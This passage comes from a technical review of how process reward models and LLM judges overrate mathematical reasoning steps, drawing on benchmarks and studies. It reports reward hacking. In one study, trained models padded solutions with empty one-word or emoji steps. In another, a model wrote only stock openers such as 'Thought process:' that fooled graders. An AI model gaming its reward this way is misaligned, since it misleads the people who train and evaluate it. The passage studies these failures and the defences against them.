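where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and τ that of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would have to vary about 1.3 times as much as the original scores. But their plot of Math-Shepherd's scores does not look like random noise. The corrupted solutions drifted upwards while the correct ones stayed roughly where they were. That is a more serious fault, because it means that reordering led the PRM to overrate wrong solutions in particular.

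Some of the change in scores may have been justified, because some edits made the solutions invalid. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions without seeing the PRM scores. They judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions invalid, against 3.6% of those with inserted steps and 1.1% of those with confidence markers. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid edits the annotators found, but people checked only a sample, so others probably remain. The reordering was also partly designed to exploit the PRM, since two of its three variants moved the highest-scoring movable step to the front or the back.

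### Attempts to detect the edits

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. In the table, AUROC measures how well a method separates edited solutions from unedited ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Defence | Inserted steps detected | Reordering detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores | 19% | 34% | 0.72 |
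| Subtract 0.02 per step from the score | 13% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Compare the score with those of unedited solutions | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |

The false alarm rates were between 1% and 6%.

The 19% detection rate of the method that also used the critic looks better when compared with the inflation rates. The method flags an edited solution only if the lower of the two scores is more than 10% above the PRM's original score. Inserted steps raised Math-Shepherd's score by that much in only about 22% of solutions, so the method detected most of the cases that mattered. But both this method and the length penalty compare an edited solution with its original, which someone who receives a padded solution does not normally have.

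Shihab and colleagues say the third method fails because edited scores stay within the normal range. A simpler reason may be that the method, as they define it, flags unusually low scores, so it could not catch a solution if padding had raised its score.

*EST-PRM* uses templates such as "Before continuing, I'll verify the current state" alongside plain summaries and does not separate their effects. Its results therefore cannot show whether a PRM responds to repetition or to the promise of a check. The edits also came from fixed templates, and Shihab and colleagues note that an attacker who adapted the edits to a particular PRM might find worse weaknesses. The study used only mathematics problems.

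### Steps that only name an action

Well before *EST-PRM*, researchers had noticed that PRMs gave empty steps high scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on hard labels from eight rollouts. They then trained a language model of the same size on the sum of the PRM's step scores, plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji.

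One of their examples asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. These are some of the steps and their scores:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| "Understand pattern" | 0.98 |
| "Find known numbers" | 0.97 |
| "Establish formula" | 0.96 |
| "Plug numbers into formula" | 0.94 |
| "Solve" | 0.93 |
| "ready" | 0.12 |
| "nothing" | 0.13 |

The first five steps name an action without performing it, and the solution never states a pattern or a formula. These steps make no claim that could be true or false, so validity hardly applies to them, and their scores are far too high as measures of progress. The scores are probably high because of hard labels, which mark a step as correct if the completer solves the problem from there in at least one of eight attempts. The completer was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a heading such as "Understand pattern" would not stop it from doing that.

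By contrast, the PRM gave the steps "ready" and "nothing" low scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would have classified both as wrong. They still earned reward because the training method added up the scores, and even a score of 0.12 raises the total. The whole output earned 146.42, of which the first five steps contributed only 4.78. In this example the PRM did rate the emptiest steps as poor, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it "cannot effectively classify meaningless repetition as poor".

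They confirmed the effect by editing a finished solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. Adding lines such as "Step done" or repeating a middle step raised the total score far above the original's. Dividing the total by the number of steps stopped both edits from inflating the score, but repeating the last sentence, "The answer is: 110", enough times still inflated it. Each repetition raises the mean if the PRM scores that line above the solution's average.

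Gao and colleagues tried two changes that remove the incentive. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a restatement that scores 0.95 gets zero, and "ready" gets −0.78. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The last step gets no PRM reward, and when the other steps' rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels, so extra steps cannot increase the total. With both changes, the language model solved 31.4% of MATH problems, against 30.6% when it was rewarded only for correct answers and 11.2% after one round of training with the raw PRM scores.

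The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a similar property because it is the logarithm of the step's score, which is never positive. A restatement scored at 0.95 lowers the total reward by about 0.05, and "ready" lowers it by about 2.12. Under any of these schemes, the PRM can still score restatements highly for validity without encouraging a language model to write more of them.

The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes several studies in which trained models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

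Repetition within a single step can also raise its score. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions consistently scored higher. A duplicated sentence is a restatement within one step, so this is evidence of overrating that does not depend on averaging over steps.

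Their results also match *EST-PRM*'s finding that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is more affected than Math-Shepherd. Zheng and colleagues corrected the scores for length and used the PRMs to choose among 16 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the chosen solutions became 44% shorter and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. With Math-Shepherd, they became 28% shorter and accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.2%. The correction applies to length in general, so the chosen solutions may contain fewer wordy explanations as well as fewer restatements.

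Penalizing length alone did much less. On the same problems, it made the solutions chosen by Zheng and colleagues' own base PRM 11% shorter and left accuracy at 44.8%. Their full method, which also trains a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from length and style, raised accuracy to 49.2%. They suggest that a length penalty alone removes useful steps along with redundant ones, because it lowers the score of a necessary calculation as much as that of a restatement of the same length.

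## Phrases that announce a check or express certainty

A sentence such as "Let me double-check" adds nothing to a solution if no checking follows. It might still raise a PRM's score, because careful mathematical writing often contains such sentences. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the announcement itself on PRM scores.

### Four ways to follow a calculation

Suppose a solution to the invented problem divides 100 by 6 to get 16.67 and concludes that there are 16 multiples of 6 from 1 to 100. The table shows four possible next sentences and what would have happened to each if the solution had wrongly rounded up to 17.

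| Kind of sentence | Example | If the solution had claimed 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced check | "Let me double-check this count. Yes, it is correct." | The same words would fit. |
| Repeated calculation | "100 ÷ 6 = 16.67, so there are 16." | It might catch a slip in the division, but would probably repeat the wrong rounding. |
| Independent check | "6 × 16 = 96 and 6 × 17 = 102, so there are 16." | 102 is over 100, which exposes the mistake. |
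| Word of certainty | "Clearly, there are 16 multiples of 6." | The same words would fit, with 17 for 16. |

These sentences can affect only their own scores and those of the steps that follow. They cannot change the score of the original count, because a standard PRM scores each step without using the steps after it.

A check is evidence for a result only if a wrong result would be less likely to pass it. Let p be the probability that the count is right before the check, and let q be the probability that a wrong count passes. If a right count always passes, the probability that the count is right after passing is

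p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If a count has a probability of p = 0.8 of being correct, an independent check that only one in ten wrong counts would pass raises that probability to 0.98. A repeated calculation that half of wrong counts would pass raises it to 0.89. Announcing a check or writing "clearly" leaves it at 0.80 if the language model does so just as readily after a wrong count (q = 1). An independent check can therefore justify a noticeably higher score and a repeated calculation a slightly higher one, though a PRM that can do the arithmetic itself needs neither.

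Researchers often count a check only if the text announces it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) computes a self-reflection score from a list of expressions that includes "wait", "recheck" and "let's verify". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) instructs a language model to classify a step as reflection only if the step refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning. Both rules would count the empty check in the table and miss the independent one, which contains only arithmetic.

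### Why a PRM might reward the phrase

The usual hypothesis is that PRMs learn to reward these phrases because the phrases occur more often in correct solutions. Suppose a phrase is twice as common among steps labelled correct as among steps labelled wrong, whatever else the steps contain. A PRM lowers its training loss by doubling the odds it assigns to a step being correct when the step contains the phrase. A score of 0.50 then becomes 0.67, but a score of 0.95 becomes only 0.97, so the phrase changes the score most when the PRM can't judge the mathematics.

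Labelling only up to the first error could create such an association. Suppose a solution counts 17 multiples of 6 and then announces that the count is correct. If the count is wrong, the annotator marks it as an error and never labels the announcement. If the count is right, the announcement is true and gets a good label. Nearly all labelled announcements of this kind would therefore be true, even if language models often write false ones.

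Problem difficulty could have a similar effect. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that reasoning models, which write long solutions with many checks and revisions, reflect more on easier problems. Monte Carlo labels are also higher on easier problems, so checks would tend to get high labels even if they achieved nothing. But many open PRMs learned from the shorter solutions of ordinary language models, where this pattern may not hold.

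Some phrases could lower a step's score instead of raising it. A language model may write "wait" mainly when something has gone wrong, and a process reward model could then learn to give lower scores to steps that contain the word.

Process scores can also encourage real checks. *PAPO* (2026) compares a language model trained with its rubric-based method to one trained only on outcomes. On olympiad problems that both models solved, it reports explicit verification in 47.7% of the first model's responses and 22.7% of the second's. *PAPO* attributes the difference to higher process scores for responses that include verification. In its example, the model substitutes x = 9 back into the original equation, which is an independent check and may deserve the credit. The percentages do not show how many of the other checks were as good, and rubric scores may behave differently from the scores of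 a PRM trained on step labels.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would use pairs of prefixes that differ only in the last step, such as a count of 16 and a count of 17. After each prefix, researchers would insert one of the four kinds of sentence or a neutral sentence of the same length, then record the scores of the inserted sentence and of the next step. The difference in scores between the announced check and the neutral sentence would measure the effect of the announcement.

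The wrong prefixes matter most. After a count of 17, "Yes, it is correct" is false and should score close to 0. If it scores well above the step that gives the wrong count, the wording is raising the score. The independent check needs separate treatment because correct arithmetic would show that 17 is wrong. Researchers would have to choose between inserting a check that finds the mistake and one that contains a mistake of its own.

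This would show whether a PRM responds to the phrase, but not why. To test the co-occurrence hypothesis, researchers could add the phrases equally often to correct and wrong steps in the same training data, then train a second PRM on it. If co-occurrence causes the effect, the effect should be smaller in the second PRM.

No study appears to have done either part. The closest evidence suggests that words of certainty have a small effect. In Shihab and colleagues' test of PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such words reduced the correlation with correctness by at most 0.02. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording and extra verbiage changed most scores by less than 0.1. The effect could still be larger for announced checks, or for steps that receive intermediate scores from the PRM.

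### Whether checks change the answer

A related question is whether checks do anything for the language model that writes them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has almost no influence on the model's answer. They measure the influence of each sentence as follows:

1. Change the numbers in the sentence by up to 3, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers.
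2. Make the model answer at once by adding the words "The final result is".
3. Compare the probability of the model's original answer with and without the change.
4. Repeat the comparison after also changing the numbers in all the earlier sentences.

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences. Suppose that altering an independent check lowers the probability of 33 from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier sentences are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. The score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2, or 0.155. The second comparison is essential because a check that confirms an already correct result has little effect on the answer's probability.

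Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH problems, nearly 30% of the steps from Nemotron3-Super (120 billion parameters), about 35% from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and rounds it to 4.14. It then announces a more accurate calculation, gets 4.1421356 and rounds it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. Its lack of influence is not surprising, because it only repeats the calculation with more digits.

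In another test, the checks were correct but the earlier steps contained wrong numbers, and the model used those numbers anyway. Zhao and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activations while it processed the check, which recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. A model may therefore fail to use a check even when its mathematics is correct. A high PRM score for such a check could be accurate as a measure of validity but wrong as a prediction that the model will succeed.

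The method probably misses some useful checks, because the model has to answer immediately and can't write the correction a check might have prompted. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe.

Kang and colleagues let models finish their solutions and examined what came after the first answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in each solution, and people judged 94% of a sample of 426 extractions to be correct. They defined a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers.

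Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or with another correct one. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well reflection works, because a reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. A better measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues found a rate of only 4% to 6% in two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on solutions containing reflections. The rate did not improve when every training solution contained a successful correction. If a model keeps its wrong answers this often, q in the formula above is close to 1, so its confirmations would justify little increase in a PRM's score.

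Reflections still have some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-parameter model at its first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflections also helped in training. Models fine-tuned on solutions cut off at the sixth candidate answer were 4.05 points more accurate than those fine-tuned on solutions cut off at the first. Almost all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. Removing every check that changes nothing could therefore make a training set worse.

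### Labels for self-correction

A PRM can learn to distinguish real corrections from empty checks only if its training data contains both. Labels that stop at the first error exclude most of them. Suppose that a solution makes the mistake about multiples of 24 and then either corrects it or announces a check and keeps it:

| Step | Stop at first error | Treat all later steps as wrong | Hard label, 8 rollouts | Yang and colleagues' rules |
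|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The overlap is the 4 multiples of 24." | wrong | wrong | correct 57% of the time | wrong |
| Real correction: "Wait, 12 is divisible by both, so the overlap is the 8 multiples of 12." | no label | wrong | almost always correct | correct |
| Empty check: "Let me double-check the overlap. Yes, it is 4." | no label | wrong | correct 57% of the time | wrong |

The rollout column assumes, as before, that the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from the mistake, and that the empty check does not change this chance.

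The last column follows the rules in *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). Under error propagation, a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under error cessation, a step counts as correct if it fixes the error or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to write long solutions divided into meaningful steps, and had a reasoning model label each step using the two rules. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. The method needs a strong model to label the steps. When people reviewed step labels from three models, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The reviewers also saw each model's reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree.

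Existing PRMs judged solutions with corrected mistakes less accurately than solutions with no errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was right about 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those that made a mistake, corrected it and reached the right answer. Math-Shepherd's accuracy fell from 79% to 27%, and Skywork-PRM's from 93% to 59%. Part of the drop may depend on how a correct solution is defined, since a corrected solution does contain a wrong step.

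The step-level results are more relevant to overrating. Yang and colleagues report precision and recall, which imply these numbers of approved steps for every 100 correct steps in their test set:

| PRM | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 96 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97 | 56 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 38 | 6 |
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 81 | 14 |

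Their PRM approved a quarter as many wrong steps as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but also rejected more correct ones. The test labels came partly from o1, so the test may favour a PRM trained on a reasoning model's labels under the same rules.

When choosing among 64 solutions, their PRM reached 81.6% on 500 MATH problems, against 77.8% for the next best. The labels after the first error may not have been responsible. When Yang and colleagues discarded those labels and added enough other solutions to replace them, accuracy on MATH was 79.2% with or without the later labels. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, accuracy was 16.7% without the later labels and 23.3% with them, a difference of two problems. They report only Best-of-N results for this comparison, so the comparison does not show whether the later labels helped the PRM reject wrong steps.

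They also did not test empty checks separately. Their rules should mark an empty check wrong when it follows an uncorrected error, which provides examples of wrong empty checks that other datasets lack. An empty check after a correct step is true and would still count as correct, although it adds nothing.

### Judges that accept an opening phrase as an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence that stock phrases can earn credit, though it studies a different kind of grader from process reward models. These graders are language models that receive a question, a response and a reference answer, and decide whether the response is correct. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had begun to write only phrases such as "Thought process:", and the grader kept rewarding it.

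They then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, including punctuation marks and opening phrases. These are the rates at which judges accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct response on its own.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 86.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 42.6% |
| o1 | 37.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4 | 6.4% | 44.5% |

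These models are no longer current, and newer judges may do better. Asking a judge to reason before deciding was not a reliable defence. With that prompt and a majority vote over five attempts, the average acceptance rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

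These results do not carry over directly to PRMs. The judges had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer, and an opening phrase contains no answer, so accepting it is a mistake. A PRM has no reference answer and scores one step at a time. "Let's solve this problem step by step" makes no false claim, so a high score for it is not necessarily a mistake about validity. Also, most of the judges were general language models following a prompt, while a PRM is trained on labelled steps. PRMs that write a critique before scoring are closer to these judges and may share more of their weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested only opening phrases and left phrases that signal reflection or self-verification to future work.

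To fix this, they generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as incorrect responses and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on the combined data accepted the empty responses 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, respectively. The smaller judge still agreed with people about ordinary responses (κ = 0.90). Much of the improvement came from ordinary training, however. A judge built on the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained without the extra examples accepted the empty responses only 1.1% of the time on average, though on one dataset it accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time.

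Copying this repair for a PRM would train it to underrate valid steps, because many of the first sentences it would learn to call wrong restate the question. It would be better to put the same announced check after both correct and wrong steps and label it according to whether its claim is true, so that the phrase alone no longer predicts the label.

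## Fluent steps that do not follow

A fluent invalid step reads like competent mathematics but is false or does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Every tested PRM approves some of these steps, and several approve most of them. The share they approve depends on the kind of error, its position in the solution and the cut-off between "correct" and "wrong".

### Five ways to go wrong

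Suppose a solution to the invented problem has correctly counted 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The next step could fail in any of these ways:

| Form | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "Since 100 ÷ 12 ≈ 9.3, the two counts share 9 numbers." | 100 ÷ 12 is about 8.3. |
| Missing condition | "Adding the two counts gives 25 + 16 = 41." | The sum is the answer only if no number is in both counts. |
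| Unsupported assumption | "A quarter of all numbers are multiples of 4, so a quarter of the 16 multiples of 6 are too." | Multiples of 6 are all even, so half of them are multiples of 4. |
| Contradiction | "We start from the 24 multiples of 4." | An earlier step counted 25. |
| Jump to the answer | "Allowing for the overlap, the answer is 33." | No step has found the overlap. |

Unlike the other four, the jump makes a true claim, so a PRM that detects only false statements would not reject it. Its Monte Carlo labels are also high, because the completer continues from a solution that already gives the right answer and will almost always repeat that answer.

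### Errors that language models make themselves

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects natural errors. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each.

Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more read it until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never got three matching verdicts, which were about 30% of the total. The experts also had a reference solution for each problem, because they had hesitated over many olympiad problems without one.

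By design, half of the solutions in each set reach the correct answer. The share of these that contain a wrong step rises steeply with difficulty:

| Problem set | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

No single model was responsible for the pattern.

Natural errors can be hard to locate even for experts. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the flawless solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The solutions discarded because experts couldn't agree probably include some of the subtlest errors, so PRMs may do worse in practice than on the benchmark.

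The experts could mark a step wrong for a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification. They did not record the type of error because Zheng and colleagues considered the types too hard to separate. ProcessBench therefore measures how often PRMs miss natural errors, but not which types they miss.

### Errors planted by kind

To compare kinds of error, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite flawless solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular kind of error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found over 92% of the changes suitable. The resulting benchmark, PRMBench, has 6,216 cases in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM accepts several routes to the same answer.

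The table gives the false-positive rate in the other eight categories, calculated from the accuracies Song and colleagues report. The rows are in order of the average position of the first error.

| Planted error | First error at step | Qwen-PRM-7B | Qwen-PRM-72B | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 4.9 | 83.7% | 77.2% | 41.4% | 33.8% |
| Missing condition | 6.2 | 81.9% | 75.9% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
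| Rule from another domain | 6.8 | 60.9% | 41.3% | 39.5% | 19.6% |
| Redundant step | 7.8 | 96.5% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 29.6% |
| False statement | 8.0 | 56.7% | 49.4% | 32.0% | 44.6% |
| Subtly altered statement | 8.3 | 62.7% | 55.7% | 37.2% | 60.7% |
| Contradiction | 9.1 | 62.4% | 45.5% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Confident false statement | 11.4 | 39.5% | 35.9% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| *Correct steps rejected, all categories* | | 4.6% | 6.2% | 48.5% | 17.1% |

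Math-Shepherd's low rates are not a sign of skill, because it also rejects almost half of the correct steps.

The three PRMs approve redundant steps most often, but a redundant step can be valid. In one case, a solution to a currency problem has already worked out that 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, and the edited version adds a step confirming the computation. GPT-4o's lower rate does not show that it judges validity better, because the test asks for a redundancy score as well as a validity score. A prompted language model can give both, while most PRMs produce only one. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral steps to make them stricter about redundancy, but removing those steps would give a PRM fewer examples of redundancy without labelling any as wrong.

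Circular steps are harder to classify. In one altered solution, the problem is to find x³ − 2x + 1, given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The solution assumes that the value is 2 "for verification", substitutes x + 1 for x², and concludes that the assumption is right. The algebra does confirm the value, but the solution never explains where the 2 came from, so a PRM could reasonably reject the assumption and accept the lines after it.

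The clearest evidence that PRMs overrate validity comes from steps that are wrong because they omit a necessary condition. Qwen-PRM-7B approved 82% of these steps, and the model ten times its size still approved 76%. Such a step may contain no false statement, so a PRM has to detect what is missing.

### Early errors are harder to catch

The position of the error may explain some of these differences. Song and colleagues found that PRMs catch more errors when the errors come later in the solution, while the accuracy of proprietary language models stays about the same. If redundant steps are excluded, the false-positive rates of all three PRMs in the table tend to fall as the errors in a category appear later. Confident false statements, which the PRMs catch most often, first appear at step 11.4 on average, more than five steps later than missing conditions. The low false-positive rates for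 confident errors are therefore weak evidence that a confident tone helps PRMs detect errors.

GPT-4o's results help separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of its type. Its approval rates do not follow the order of the table, but it still approved 65% of steps with missing conditions and 61% of those with subtly altered statements, compared with 20% of those that used rules from another domain. Missing conditions therefore seem hard to detect in themselves. However, GPT-4o is an imperfect comparison because it also inserted the errors.

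*Socratic-PRMBench* (May 2025) shows a similar link with position on different problems. Its developers fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model to write solutions in which a tag marks what each step is doing. They kept solutions that had correct answers and passed a step-by-step check by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then planted errors of 20 types, and Gemini 2.5 Pro removed unsuitable cases, leaving 2,995. On a tenth of the data, Gemini's decisions matched those of human reviewers 93.3% of the time.

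The scores below are averages over the error types for each kind of step. They use PRMBench's measure, which is the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct steps and wrong steps. Higher scores are better.

| What the step does | First error at step | Qwen-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the problem | 1.5 | 60 | 53 | 61 |
| Splits it into parts | 3.0 | 57 | 58 | 65 |
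| Gathers facts and rules | 3.1 | 59 | 58 | 66 |
| Draws a conclusion | 5.4 | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| Checks earlier work | 6.9 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Combines results | 7.2 | 79 | 67 | 74 |

*Socratic-PRMBench* attributes the low scores in the first three rows to training data with too few steps of those kinds. That is plausible, but GPT-4o, which is not a PRM, shows much the same trend.

Another explanation is that an early error makes more of the later steps wrong. When a solution misstates the problem, an average of 4.2 of its 8.5 steps count as errors, compared with 2.0 of 8.5 when the error is in combining results. Suppose a solution to the invented problem starts by restating it as finding the numbers divisible by 4 *and* by 6. Every later line may follow from that one. A PRM that checks each line only against the line before it will approve all of them, so one mistake will count as several false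 positives.

The row for checks is relevant to the empty checks discussed in the previous section because one of its two error types is a check that fails to notice a wrong result. In this row, Math-Shepherd scored 72.1 and Qwen-PRM-7B scored 64.1, although Qwen-PRM-7B scored higher overall (68.0 against 64.4). The row has only 215 cases, and there is no version with the wording of the check removed, so it is unclear whether the wording caused the misses.

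### A PRM that rejects most correct steps

Not all PRMs overrate steps. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 93.0% of the wrong steps in *Socratic-PRMBench* but accepted only 22.7% of the correct ones.

However, Skywork-PRM's strictness was not useful. About a third of the steps in the benchmark are wrong, and the two accuracies imply that only about 39% of the steps it rejected were wrong, compared with about 71% for Qwen-PRM-7B.

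The strictness may also come from the cut-off rather than the model. Song and colleagues report two incompatible results for Skywork-PRM-7B on PRMBench. In one table it judges 30.1% of correct steps and 79.7% of wrong steps correctly, and in another 88.5% and 42.7%. The results by category show the same split, with Skywork-PRM accepting 88.8% of the correct steps in the category of confident false statements but only 24.9% in the category of ordinary false statements. Both categories come from the same stock of correct solutions, so the gap is hard to explain unless the researchers used different settings. *Socratic-PRMBench* used their evaluation software and may have inherited the stricter setting.

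Zheng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting the Skywork models' cut-off to the value that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. With that cut-off, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 41.9% of the flawless solutions on Omni-MATH and found the first error in 14.0% of the flawed ones. It rejected many solutions but usually marked the wrong step. Choosing the best cut-off for Omni-MATH raised F1 only from 21.0 to 23.1, so a poor cut-off does not explain the model's weakness there.

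Math-Shepherd is safer evidence that not all process reward models overrate steps, since nothing suggests that its results depend on conflicting settings. On PRMBench, it correctly classified 61.1% of the wrong steps but only 51.5% of the correct ones.

### Planted and natural errors give different rankings

The three benchmarks do not agree on which PRMs are good:

| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench |
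|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 43.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 | 64.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 | 48.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 70.8 |

The columns use different scales. A PRM that approved every step would score about 46 on PRMBench, where about one step in six is wrong, but 0 on ProcessBench, because it would find no errors. A PRM that scores 54 on PRMBench is therefore close to useless. Human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample from PRMBench.

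The rankings can still be compared. Qwen-PRM-7B leads the PRMs in all three columns, but Skywork-PRM falls from a close second on PRMBench to last on *Socratic-PRMBench*, and Math-Shepherd rises from last to second. Both of these benchmarks use errors that GPT-4o planted, so the difference between planted and natural errors cannot be the only reason the rankings differ.

There are several reasons to expect planted errors to behave differently from natural ones:

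- A natural error is one that a language model found plausible enough to write. A PRM built on a similar model may find it plausible for the same reason. GPT-4o plants an error on request, whether or not a model would have made it.
- An edited solution may have a visible join where the new lines meet the old ones. A PRM could detect the join without understanding the error.
- The label of a planted error depends on what GPT-4o was asked to do, while experts decide the label of a natural error after reading the solution.
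- On ProcessBench a PRM must identify the first wrong step exactly, while the other two benchmarks judge every step separately.

The labels are a problem because they can mark valid steps as wrong. In one example from Song and colleagues, a solution has to find the product of sin²(π/8) and sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines, and eight lines are labeled wrong. But the line that gives the formula is true, the next two apply it correctly, and a later one is correct that the detour does not help. A PRM that approved those four lines would be right about their validity but would still lose points.

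Another line in the detour does miscalculate, replacing sin(π/4) with 1. Math-Shepherd gave the line 73.8 out of 100, close to the 80.4 it gave a correct use of a trigonometric identity earlier in the solution. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM that also rates redundancy, gave the line 49.2.

Performance on planted errors also predicts little about Best-of-N performance. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. Math-Shepherd, which had the lowest PRMBench score, chose a correct solution 74.3% of the time, while Qwen-PRM-7B, which had the highest, did so 73.4% of the time. Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.05 between PRMBench scores and Best-of-8 accuracy, and take this to mean that PRMs fail to detect faulty routes to correct answers. But the seven PRMs differed by less than three points in Best-of-8 accuracy, so their ranking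 could easily have been different. With thirteen PRMs and four problem sets, the correlation was 0.28.

The evidence from other sciences is less discouraging than Song and colleagues suggest. They also planted errors in 5,504 solutions to physics, chemistry and biology problems, and report that PRMs did worse on them. But Qwen-PRM-7B scored between 65.8 and 66.9 in the three subjects, against 65.5 in mathematics. A score near 66 is also a better result in these subjects than in mathematics, because more than a third of the steps are wrong and a PRM that approved everything would score only about 39.

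### Does the score depend on the problem?

A step can follow from the lines before it and still not fit the problem. If PRMs mostly measure whether a solution is internally consistent, they will overrate such steps. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by removing or altering parts of the model's input. They used three PRMs, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter outcome model. They used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution.

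They made six changes:

- remove the question
- remove the first half of the steps
- remove the second half of the steps
- remove all the steps and keep only the final answer
- pair the solution with a different question
- replace the numbers in the question with random ones

The plots for the smallest PRM show the absolute change in score. Removing the question changed scores least. Replacing its numbers changed them more, especially on GSM8K, and removing all the steps changed them most. The plots do not separate increases from decreases, so they do not show which edits led to overrating.

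The Best-of-N results are easier to interpret. The table gives average accuracy on four problem sets. The two Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions, and the two Llama models, both from the RLHFlow project, chose among 8.

| | Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Skywork-PRM-7B | Llama PRM-8B | Llama outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
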